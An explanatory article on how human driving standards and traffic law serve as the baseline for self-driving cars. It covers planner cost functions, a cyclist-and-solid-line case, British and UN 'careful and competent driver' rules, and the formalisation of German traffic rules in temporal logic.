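# Human driving standards and traffic law as the baseline for self-driving cars

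## What a self-driving car decides, and four meanings of "human standard"

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate, brake and respond to traffic without a person watching the road. The hardware and software that do this are its automated driving system. Engineers build each system for an operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is supposed to drive. When Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, it confined the cars to one area and widened that area as operating data came in (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026).

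Within its operating domain, a self-driving car has to decide how fast to go, when to yield, how much room to leave and whether to break a rule, as human drivers do on every trip. Developers and regulators mostly look to human driving for the answers. The human baseline is the human standard they choose for designing or judging a machine's driving. They can draw on more than a century of written rules, court decisions and shared habits, but these sources disagree with one another and all rely on a human driver to fill the gaps.

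### From sensors to a path

In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, data pass through a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite positioning supply raw measurements. Localisation software compares these with a map to locate the car. Perception software detects vehicles, people and drivable road, and prediction software forecasts where each moving thing will go over the next several seconds. The motion planner then chooses the car's path and speed for those seconds, and control software turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

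*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into route, behaviour and trajectory. Engineers have largely solved route planning, which is much like what a satnav does. Behaviour planning means choosing whether to follow, change lanes or yield, and trajectory planning means computing the exact movement that carries out the choice. Nearly all disputes about driving standards are about behaviour and trajectory.

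To choose among possible paths, a planner has to rank them. The usual tool is a cost function, a formula that gives each path a penalty score, and the planner takes the path with the lowest score. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple one:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum penalises straying from the path, the second penalises jerky steering, and the weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each counts. Raising C₂ makes the car steer more smoothly but follow the path less closely. Planners can also score travel distance, passenger comfort, energy use and collision risk, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026).

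A hard constraint, unlike a cost, removes paths from consideration altogether. Some constraints are physical, such as the car's turning radius. A programmer can also write a rule of the road as a constraint, for instance by excluding every path that crosses a double yellow line. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialist moral theories, which judge acts by their results, and constraints to deontological theories, which put some acts off limits. They favour a constraint for collisions with pedestrians. A programmer could instead give a collision a cost a million times that of a sharp turn of the wheel, but when one cost is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation becomes unreliable and the car may make abrupt or extreme movements.

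The more constraints a programmer adds, the more likely it is that no path satisfies them all. A common remedy is the soft constraint, which the software enforces as long as some path satisfies every constraint. When no path does, the software replaces the soft constraint with a very high penalty for violating it and looks for the least bad path.

Many newer systems replace the chain of modules with one neural network, trained end-to-end to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration. Tesla did this in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must still supervise. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cautions that the "end-to-end" label covers a wide range of networks, many of which keep internal structure for planning. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training commonly has two stages. The network first learns to copy recorded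 human driving (imitation learning). It is then trained further, largely in simulation, with rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins, smoother motion and legality. These rewards serve the same purpose as the costs in a hand-built planner, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh smoothness against a safety margin, although that decision is harder to look up afterwards.

### A cyclist and a solid line

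Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars often starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot posed in 1967. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and its driver can only steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use the problem's many variants to ask when, if ever, it is right to sacrifice one person to save more.

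Few cars will ever face that choice, but many will come up behind a slow cyclist. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put such a case to 18 specialists in automated driving. A self-driving car is taking a passenger to an important meeting on a two-way road, where double solid yellow lines prohibit crossing from either side. A cyclist ahead is riding at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty. The case is based on a video of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, which stayed behind the cyclist for an extended period.

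The car has to cross the line to pass the cyclist with enough room. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) models a lane 3 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, which leaves 1.2 metres for the cyclist and the gap together. In Britain, under Rule 163 in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, drivers should leave a gap of at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph.

Staying behind the cyclist delays the passenger and everyone queuing behind the car. At 13 km/h, the cyclist's speed in the same model, a kilometre takes over four and a half minutes; at 50 km/h it takes just over one. The cyclist may not like it either. In experiments that Suryana and colleagues cite, riders felt more at risk when a car followed them for around 20 seconds. Crossing the line to pass helps all of these people, but it breaks a rule and puts some risk on anyone coming the other way.

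Whether the car crosses the line to pass the cyclist depends on how the programmer writes the rule. If the rule is a hard constraint, the car stays behind the cyclist for as long as the cyclist is there. A soft constraint has the same result, because the software relaxes a constraint only when it can't satisfy all of them, and following the cyclist satisfies all of them. If crossing instead carries a penalty that is weighed against delay, the car crosses once the expected delay is long enough, and the programmer sets that threshold. Suppose a simplified planner adds 1 point for each second of expected delay and 60 points for crossing. The car crosses when the expected delay exceeds a minute. If crossing adds 6,000 points, the expected delay must exceed 100 minutes. Choosing either number means judging how much a passenger's time is worth relative to a traffic rule.

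Engineers have met the same difficulty with a blocked lane. *Autonomes Fahren*, the German edition of the book that contains Gerdes and Thornton's chapter, gives an example in which an obstacle fills the lane and both lane edges are hard constraints. The car stops and cannot continue, so the car and the obstacle together form a larger obstacle for everyone behind. Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports tests of such design choices with an actual vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

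Language models' decisions also depend on the priorities people give them. For *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, a picture and description of the cyclist scene and asked whether to overtake. Without further guidance, every version chose to stay behind in every run. The researchers then gave the models 13 kinds of reasons from the expert interviews, telling them to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the others, such as legality, efficiency and comfort, against one another. With these reasons and an instruction to reason step by step, the largest version chose to overtake in all 30 runs and the smallest in 8 of 30.

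That is weak evidence that such models weigh reasons well. The researchers chose their final set-up partly because it agreed with the experts. Its decisions also changed with how long an explanation the model could give, which should have no bearing on whether it is safe to pull out. When the researchers added an oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision, the set-up overtook in 93% of runs if the model could explain itself at length and in none if it had to be brief.

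### Four answers from four human standards

A developer who wants the car to do "what a human driver should do" behind this cyclist could mean any of four standards.

One meaning is the traffic code, the written rules of the road in a jurisdiction. Under Section 21460 of the California Vehicle Code (2024), a driver may not go to the left of double solid yellow lines except where the section permits it. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* also instructs drivers to stay to the right of them, with listed exceptions. On the road in the interviews, where the lines prohibit crossing, a car following the code would wait behind the cyclist. Britain's nearest equivalent is a double white line with the solid line on the driver's side. Under Rule 129, in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a driver may cross that line if necessary to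 overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, provided the road is clear. A car in Britain may therefore cross to pass a cyclist travelling at 13 km/h (about 8 mph), but not one who speeds up to 12 mph.

Common driving practice is looser and allows the car to pass if the other lane looks clear. Several of the experts expected a human in the Tesla to lose patience, take the wheel and pass. There is little evidence of what drivers actually do in this situation. Suryana and colleagues rely on the video and on a dataset of natural driving, in which people who overtook with a vehicle coming towards them did so with an average of 3.3 seconds left before a collision. That figure suggests that common practice includes some very tight passes, but it doesn't show how often drivers cross a solid line to pass a bicycle.

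The law also uses the standard of an ideal driver, who is more attentive and more skilled than average. The courts' "careful and competent" driver is one version. This standard rests on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users, which goes beyond the traffic code. Part of this duty appears in Britain's Highway Code, where Rule 144 prohibits driving "without due care and attention". A careful driver stays well behind the cyclist and passes only with plenty of room and a clear view far ahead. Near a bend or the brow of a hill, this driver waits even behind a cyclist travelling at 8 mph. Rule 129 would otherwise allow the driver to pass, but the Highway Code also warns against overtaking where there is any doubt.

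On the Californian road, the careful driver also waits, except to avoid a collision. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes argues that a self-driving car should break a traffic rule only when it must do so to avoid one. A passenger's meeting would not justify crossing the double yellow line. If the cyclist swerved into the car's path and the opposite lane were empty, the car could cross the line and still meet its duty of care.

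"Human standard" can also mean the moral views people state when asked. In the interviews by Suryana and colleagues, the only expert who held that the car should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one with a background in the law of automated vehicles. Several others thought it should cross the line, citing the flow of traffic, the stress on a cyclist with a car close behind, and the frustration of passengers. Nearly everyone put safety first, while obeying the rule mattered as long as it didn't interfere much with other goals. The later *CARE-Drive* paper describes a clear majority for overtaking.

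These are the views of 18 professionals, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and referrals. The questions about the scenario asked what the car *would* do, and some experts volunteered opinions about what it *should* do. Cyclists or the general public might answer differently.

### One driver and a whole fleet

A human driver behind the cyclist decides what to do in a few seconds, for one car on one road. Engineers set a self-driving car's weights, constraints or rewards long before it meets the cyclist. They had time to think and consult a lawyer, so they can't defend their choices by saying they had to decide quickly. Gerdes and Thornton expect courts and the public to scrutinize the engineers' choices closely whenever someone gets hurt.

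Suryana and colleagues point out that drivers handle such trade-offs case by case, while a developer must encode them across all vehicles. A risk too small for any one driver to notice can therefore cause regular crashes across a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that one crossing in 100,000 ends in a crash. A driver who crosses 20 times a year can expect one crash in 5,000 years, while a fleet of 3,000 cars that each cross once a day can expect about eleven a year. Shared software also makes mistakes easier to fix, since the developer can send a corrected version to every car.

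Finally, a company makes the choice, and its customer is the passenger, not the cyclist. It can adjust the weights to suit its business. Gerdes and Thornton imagine an automated taxi that puts more weight on its passengers' comfort and an automated ambulance that keeps a wider distance from pedestrians. A company also has to make its programming consistent with what it tells the public. Ford, whose engineers worked with Gerdes, has a corporate policy of always following the law. In the interview for Stanford HAI, Gerdes says he sees no legal basis for such a company to let its cars speed because surrounding traffic is speeding. A company that programs its cars to edge over a double yellow line to pass a bicycle makes a policy of what would be a minor offence by an individual driver.

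## Choosing which human driver to match

Human drivers differ widely in skill and care, so anyone who wants a self-driving car to drive as well as a human has to choose which kind of driver it should match. Great Britain has made this choice in stages and mostly in public. Two law-reform bodies began consulting on automated vehicles in 2018, Parliament settled part of the standard in 2024, and ministers published a draft of the rest in June 2026.

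### Three candidates

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reported how people had divided over three possible standards. From most to least demanding, a self-driving car would have to be:

1. as safe as someone who drives competently and carefully
2. as safe as someone who has no "fault accidents", meaning accidents for which that driver is to blame
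3. safer overall than the average human driver

Competent and careful drivers cause far fewer crashes than the average, which includes everyone on the road, even the drowsy, the drunk and the disqualified. Suppose careful drivers cover 95% of miles and crash once every million miles, while impaired drivers cover the other 5% and crash once every 50,000. The average is then 1.95 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car could crash less often than that average and still crash almost twice as often as a careful driver.

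None of the three options won a majority. Of 89 responses, 24 favoured the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five the driver with no at-fault accidents. The other 38 proposed variations or something else.

Developers who favoured the average driver mostly worried about delay. Five AI, a British developer, argued that a high initial standard would be impossible to meet or prove before deployment, so the public would lose the benefits in the meantime. Others accepted the average as a starting point but wanted a safety margin. Their suggestions ranged from 5% safer, rising every other year, to a 75% cut in casualties per kilometre.

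The Law Commissions saw a problem with requiring self-driving cars to be only slightly safer than the average human driver. Regulators would have to accept occasional crashes of the kind drunk drivers cause, but society doesn't accept the deaths that bad drivers cause as a normal part of driving. It prosecutes the drivers, and courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving between 2009 and 2018.

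Supporters of the no-fault option thought it easier to quantify than "competent and careful". But it requires a definition of fault, and one respondent wanted to replace the legal definition with a technical one that a machine could check. A driver can also avoid blame without being especially careful, since someone who never brakes early for other people's mistakes may have many crashes without being at fault for any of them.

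Respondents disagreed about what else to hold constant. Insurers suggested comparing self-driving cars with people driving cars that have the best driver-assistance technology. Others said regulators should compare automated buses with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, and automated motorway driving with human motorway driving. The Law Commissions wanted a comparison with British drivers, because road deaths in some American states and EU countries are more than four times as high as in Britain.

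Nobody in the consultation argued that the economic or social benefits of self-driving cars would justify more road injuries. The Law Commissions concluded that the choice beyond that minimum depends on which risks the public will accept, and that elected ministers should make it. They recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a measurable standard that includes a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain.

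### What Parliament settled

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State can authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally, without a person controlling it or watching the road. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore allows for some infractions, but the explanatory notes give no figure.

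The Secretary of State must prepare a statement of safety principles for judging safety, with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these cars than without them. The second aim adds to the first because the effect on road safety also depends on which journeys the cars replace. A robotaxi that drives as safely as a careful driver improves road safety if its passengers would otherwise have driven home tired, but may reduce it if they would have taken the bus.

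Parliament has to approve the first version of the statement, and ministers cannot authorise any car under the Act until the statement takes effect.

### Ten principles and no number

In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport published its draft statement on 17 June and asked for comments. Parliament had let ministers choose a standard equivalent to careful and competent drivers or a higher one. The department proposes "equivalent", as a minimum. Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

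1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all in Great Britain, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
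9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they will operate

The tenth principle also covers the use of human driving as evidence. A developer may compare its car with human drivers, or use data derived from them, but the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. Ordinary crash statistics don't describe that group because they include drunk drivers and people on their phones. Recordings of typical traffic don't describe it either, unless the speeding is filtered out.

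The draft sets no numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gives several reasons. The cars will have no safety record to inform their first authorisation. Early fleets in Great Britain will be too small, and confined to too few places, to produce statistically significant results. Local comparisons are unreliable because human crash rates vary by type of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.

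The Law Commissions cite a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that supports the department's position, at least for deaths. Automated cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they cause 20% fewer deaths than the average American driver. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 176 years to drive that far. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so regulators can learn from them sooner, but still only after deployment.

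Officials will therefore look at how a car behaves. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the agency that approves vehicle types to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for automated cars. They intend to use it first for commercial pilots and later for authorisation. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles as a group will be as safe as such drivers.

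That step is the weakest in the argument. An examiner can infer a lot from a learner's short drive because the learner has human eyes and a human understanding of the world. A learner who gives way properly to one cyclist will almost certainly recognise the next. A car's software may handle a hundred cyclists correctly but fail on one whose bicycle carries an unusual load, and every other car running that software may fail in the same way. The department will have to report each year on the authorised fleet's performance, which provides a check on the inference, but only after the public has borne the risk.

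The department has not yet finished the statement. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published on 10 September by the transport-technology industry body ITS UK, supported the draft but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. After the consultation, ministers must lay a version before Parliament. The department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

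### Too low for a machine?

Before drafting the principles, officials asked for evidence on what the standard should be and received 80 responses. The Department for Transport's summary of these responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), records a common complaint that "careful and competent" is too low a standard for a machine that doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Some respondents thought this standard implied that the government accepts the present number of deaths. Others expected the public to demand more from machines than from people.

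Reaction time illustrates the complaint. According to the summary, courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive and respond to a hazard. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 21 metres in that time. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, a careful human driver would hit the child before beginning to brake, and would not be considered careless. A machine that could begin braking after half a second would have travelled about 7 metres, leaving 13 metres in which to slow down. If it took 1.6 seconds instead, it would match the human driver but lose its main advantage.

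The department doesn't dispute that machines may do better, but it makes three arguments against requiring them to. The first is that nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could test. When officials asked what one would look like, respondents mostly listed behaviours that others had already listed under "careful and competent", such as anticipating hazards and obeying the rules. The suggestions included detecting hazards earlier, but industry respondents said that no measurable version of the higher standard existed.

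Second, a higher standard would delay the cars and their safety benefits. This argument depends on who is driving in the meantime. If a self-driving car as safe as a careful driver replaces an average driver, each year of delay leads to deaths that the car could have prevented, even if a better car would eventually have saved more lives. The argument also depends on early cars meeting the standard. One respondent warned that early deployment might increase collisions and asked the government to acknowledge the risk. The department points to crash data from Waymo's American robotaxis as evidence that current cars outperform the average driver, while noting that other companies' cars may not.

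The third argument is about harmonisation. International rules use the same careful and competent standard, so a higher British one could require developers to produce extra evidence for just one market. Some respondents thought this would make Britain less attractive to investors.

These arguments mainly concern what a regulator can administer now. They don't justify letting a car hit the child when it could have braked in time. The department could keep its general standard and still set specific requirements where machines have a measurable advantage, most obviously in reaction time. A respondent to the call for evidence suggested something similar, that automated cars should have to beat the 1.6 seconds.

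### What people hear in the phrase

The Department for Transport also studied what the public makes of "careful and competent" in its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility helped run six workshops with 84 participants, holding one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Participants heard from an expert, looked at casualty figures, sorted scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them.

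Participants disagreed about how many people are already careful and competent drivers. Most participants who drove thought most British drivers are, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. In Stirling, one participant put the share at half of all drivers, while others thought "careful and competent" should mean the top 5%.

Participants explained the phrase by describing drivers who anticipate hazards, leave space, stay calm and consider other people. They rarely mentioned crash rates. Some wanted to add "considerate" as a third word, and several mentioned common sense and intuition, which are harder to test. The rural groups split over crossing road markings much as the experts had over the cyclist and the solid line. Drivers wanted a car to cross the markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, while non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code very closely and break the law only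 to avoid an accident.

Support for the "careful and competent" standard grew over the course of the workshops. Beforehand, 38% of participants surveyed called it a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 45% were unsure. Afterwards, 73% called it reasonable. The share who agreed that it could apply to both humans and machines rose from 55% to 89%. The researchers don't claim that the participants represent the country.

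Many participants first took "careful and competent" to describe an ordinary driver. The organisers then showed them a chart that placed this standard well above the average, as a "golden standard", and support rose because people now understood it that way. The researchers recommend that official criteria equate the phrase with "the very best drivers".

British law has long used "careful and competent" to describe a minimum standard for everyone with a licence, including new drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below the level expected of a competent and careful driver. The participants endorsed a higher standard, closer to an advanced driving test, which one of them suggested as a benchmark and others liked. When the organisers described a road incident, participants rarely excused the driver and usually said that a careful and competent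 one would have avoided it. If ministers adopt the phrase in its ordinary legal sense, they can't count on the support recorded in these workshops.

When participants were asked afterwards which evidence about the cars they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

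### Pinning the driver down

Some respondents to the call for evidence thought no one could apply the standard because it has no fixed content. They pointed out that court decisions on careless and dangerous driving don't set an absolute standard either. Engineers can't wait for a judge to decide each case after the event, because they need to know beforehand what the car must do.

According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is working on an assessment for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane on motorway-type roads. The assessment would define a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners at the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would then compare the car's driving with human standards in several categories.

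This definition is more practical than the British list of behaviours because researchers could recruit people who meet the entry requirement, put them on the same roads as the car and measure what they do. It also sets a standard clearly above that of the ordinary licence-holder. But it describes people driving at their best, under assessment. It also reflects what examiners consider worth checking, and they have had little reason to check whether a candidate can tell a cyclist from a picture of a cyclist on the side of a van.

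International rules are more flexible. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported them. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their tests and simulations are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting on their cars after sale. As a general concept, the draft text also requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

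The rules are not yet in force under the 1958 treaty through which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after the vote, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the rules will take effect at the end of that period, in early 2027.

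The countries also haven't agreed on one way to apply the phrase. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal from May for guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard, taking account of national differences. A manufacturer could use a reference driver model (a mathematical model of how a human would react) or assess behaviours as the British draft does, so two companies could satisfy the same clause while matching different drivers.

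This weakens the argument from harmonisation but doesn't defeat it. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, argues in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that uniform requirements will help prevent fragmented national approaches, which have made extra work for developers. Common rules on safety management and testing can do that even if countries disagree about the ideal driver. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), treats the rules as the start of a framework that will need refinement.

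### A reasonable driver in court

A regulator has to describe the careful driver before a car goes on sale, but a court can do so after a crash. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, take the court's approach in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). They propose comparing the car's conduct in each harmful crash with that of an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human driver. The computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If a reasonable human would have avoided the harm, the computer driver would be negligent and its manufacturer would be responsible.

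Koopman and Widen object to relying on fleet averages alone. A fleet can reduce total deaths even if its cars hit pedestrians any attentive driver would have seen, and it can shift risk from people inside cars to people outside them. In their view, a manufacturer shouldn't be able to defeat a negligence claim by pointing to the rest of its fleet, just as a human driver can't defeat one by pointing to twenty years without a crash.

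The proposal also has a practical purpose in American law. Someone who sues a manufacturer over a defective product may need costly experts to examine the software and show what was wrong with its design. In a negligence case, the court can look at what the car did, such as running a red light or failing to slow for a child. The proposal is less needed in Great Britain, where the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer initially liable for injuries that an insured automated car causes while driving itself.

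The proposal answers the complaint that "careful" is undefined by relying on courts, which have never needed a definition. Judges and juries were deciding what a reasonable driver would have done long before anyone tried to write it down for a machine. This is less helpful to engineers, because past verdicts show roughly where the boundary of careful driving lies but not how many metres a car should leave beside a cyclist.

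Under the Law Commissions' scheme, regulators would also investigate individual incidents, penalise rule-breaking and require improvements. But they would not withdraw a car's authorisation over a crash that fell within the overall tolerance ministers had set, unless they had evidence that similar crashes would push the fleet outside it. The two approaches can work together, since the Law Commissions' scheme covers whether the cars may stay on the road and the other covers who is liable to the injured person.

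Some respondents to the British call for evidence rejected the human comparison altogether, because machines have different strengths and fail in different ways. A car's cameras may work poorly in weather that a person could drive in. Software may make the same mistake every time, or fail to detect that it has misinterpreted a scene. Several industry respondents preferred that regulators examine the manufacturer's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe.

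A safety case can cover failures that have no human equivalent, such as a faulty sensor or a bad software update, but it still needs a measure of acceptable safety. The UN regulation combines the two approaches, probably for this reason. The manufacturer submits a safety case, and the required general level of safety is that of a competent and careful driver. The British draft adds the ninth principle, on staying within design limits, and leaves cyber security and the explanation of a car's decisions to other parts of the regulatory framework.

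The human comparison is harder to rely on in the case of the child who steps out 20 metres ahead. Under Koopman and Widen's test, a car that took 1.6 seconds to respond was not negligent, because a reasonable human driver would have hit the child too. A court could instead ask what a reasonable driver with the car's sensors and reaction time would have done. But no such driver has ever existed, so the court would need engineers to explain how one would behave.

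## Turning traffic rules into statements a computer can check

To keep a "sufficient" distance from the car ahead, a motion planner needs the rule stated as conditions that are true or false of measured positions and speeds, because it has to apply the rule before a court could interpret it. Researchers have begun rewriting traffic codes in this form, which they call formalisation. Software can then check a planned path before the car drives it, or a recording afterwards. Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2025) argue that self-driving cars should have a computable version of the traffic rules even if they also use machine learning, and that this version should capture the content of laws written for humans.

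### From statute to formula

Much of this work concerns German law. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised motorway rules in four steps:

1. They collected the legal sources: Germany's road traffic regulations (the StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws), court decisions and lawyers' advice.
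2. They restated each rule in precise everyday language, including when it applies, so that lawyers could check it.
3. They defined each term as a condition that software can evaluate from sensor and map data.
4. They combined the conditions into a logical formula.

They then ran the formulas on recorded traffic.

Court decisions matter because statutes leave basic words undefined. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) notes that neither the StVO nor the Vienna Convention defines "overtaking". Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing a vehicle and moving back, but German courts count passing alone as overtaking. The choice of definition affects the ban on overtaking on the right. A driver who stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower car on the left has overtaken under the courts' definition but not under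 the researchers'.

Esterle and colleagues split each rule into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). Each exception becomes a further condition in the premise. The ban on passing on the right then reads roughly as follows: if a car is on a motorway or outside a built-up area, is not in an acceleration lane or a lane that branches off, and is not in dense traffic, it must not pass another car on the right.

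Each term in the premise then needs a measurable meaning. Maierhofer and colleagues define one vehicle as being in front of another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. They define two vehicles as being in the same lane if both overlap that lane on the map, so a car straddling a line is in two lanes at once.

The last step uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, until or within a given time. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if … then":

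| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A and B |
| ¬A | not A |
| A ⇒ B | if A, then B |
| G(A) | A holds at every moment from now on |
| F(A) | A holds at some moment from now on |
| P(A) | A held at the previous moment |
| O₃(A) | A held at some moment in the last 3 seconds |
| A U B | A holds until B does |

Esterle and colleagues used linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic, which adds time limits such as the 3 seconds in O₃. In both, "if A, then B" counts as satisfied whenever A is false, so a car with no vehicle ahead of it automatically satisfies a following-distance rule.

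### The duty to keep a safe distance

Under section 4(1) of the StVO, a driver must "as a rule" stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Taken literally, this would put drivers in breach whenever another vehicle pulled into the gap in front of them. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore restated the duty so that the car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, but has 3 seconds to restore that distance after another vehicle starts to cut in.

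The formula needs four conditions, each describing the self-driving car and one other vehicle:

- **SameLane**: the two vehicles share a lane.
- **InFront**: the other vehicle is ahead.
- **CutIn**: the other vehicle is straddling lanes, overlaps the car's lane and is heading further into it.
- **SafeDistance**: the gap between them exceeds a required minimum. The minimum depends on speeds, braking and reaction time, but the logic works the same way whatever the number is.

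With slightly simplified names, the rule is:

G( SameLane ∧ InFront ∧ ¬O₃(CutIn ∧ P(¬CutIn)) ⇒ SafeDistance )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. "CutIn ∧ P(¬CutIn)" means that the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not a moment ago, which is true only at the instant the manoeuvre begins. O₃ means that this happened within the last 3 seconds, and ¬ negates it, so the rule applies only if no cut-in has begun in that time. The car must then have a safe distance from the other vehicle if that vehicle is ahead in the same lane. G requires this at every moment, and the software checks it for every vehicle within sensor range.

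Suppose the required minimum is 30 metres and another car cuts in 20 metres ahead. For 3 seconds the "if" part of the rule is false, so the self-driving car complies whatever the gap. If the gap is still too short after that, the software reports a violation. A separate formula prohibits abrupt braking without a reason, but it doesn't apply while the safe distance is violated, so the car may brake to restore the gap. The 3-second exception covers only cut-ins by other cars. If the self-driving car changes lanes and ends up 20 metres behind another car, it breaks the rule immediately.

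The formula is clear, but it differs slightly from the law. The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions that nobody has listed, while the formula has exactly one. The researchers chose the 3-second period, which starts when the other vehicle begins to straddle the line, so a slow lane change can use up much of it before that vehicle is fully in the lane.

### How human drivers score

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised nine main rules and tested eight of them on drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. (The ninth protects vehicles joining from an access ramp, and the recordings contained no ramps.)

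| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.9% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Don't impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| Don't stop; don't reverse or make a U-turn; leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% each |
| All eight | 36.6% |

The perfect scores mean little, because the situations those rules cover didn't arise in the recordings. The separate violation rates add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so very few can have broken more than one. This may be because a driver following close behind another car has little chance to speed. Each recording lasted only several seconds, so the share of drivers who would obey every rule for a whole journey is presumably much smaller than in these recordings.

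Esterle and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind, with similar results in both countries. Fewer than 1% of vehicles broke the zipper-merge rule, which requires cars from two lanes to take turns where one lane ends.

Junctions are harder to formalise because vehicles arrive from several directions and signs, lights and turning all affect who goes first. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) covers stop signs, traffic lights, signed priority, left turns and the German rule that traffic from the right goes first when no other rule decides priority. At two junctions recorded by drone, almost all vehicles respected signed priority and gave way when turning left. About 90% satisfied the stop-sign rule,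 but most never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Of those that did pass one, at least about a fifth must have broken the rule. Some rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it. In simulation, 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule.

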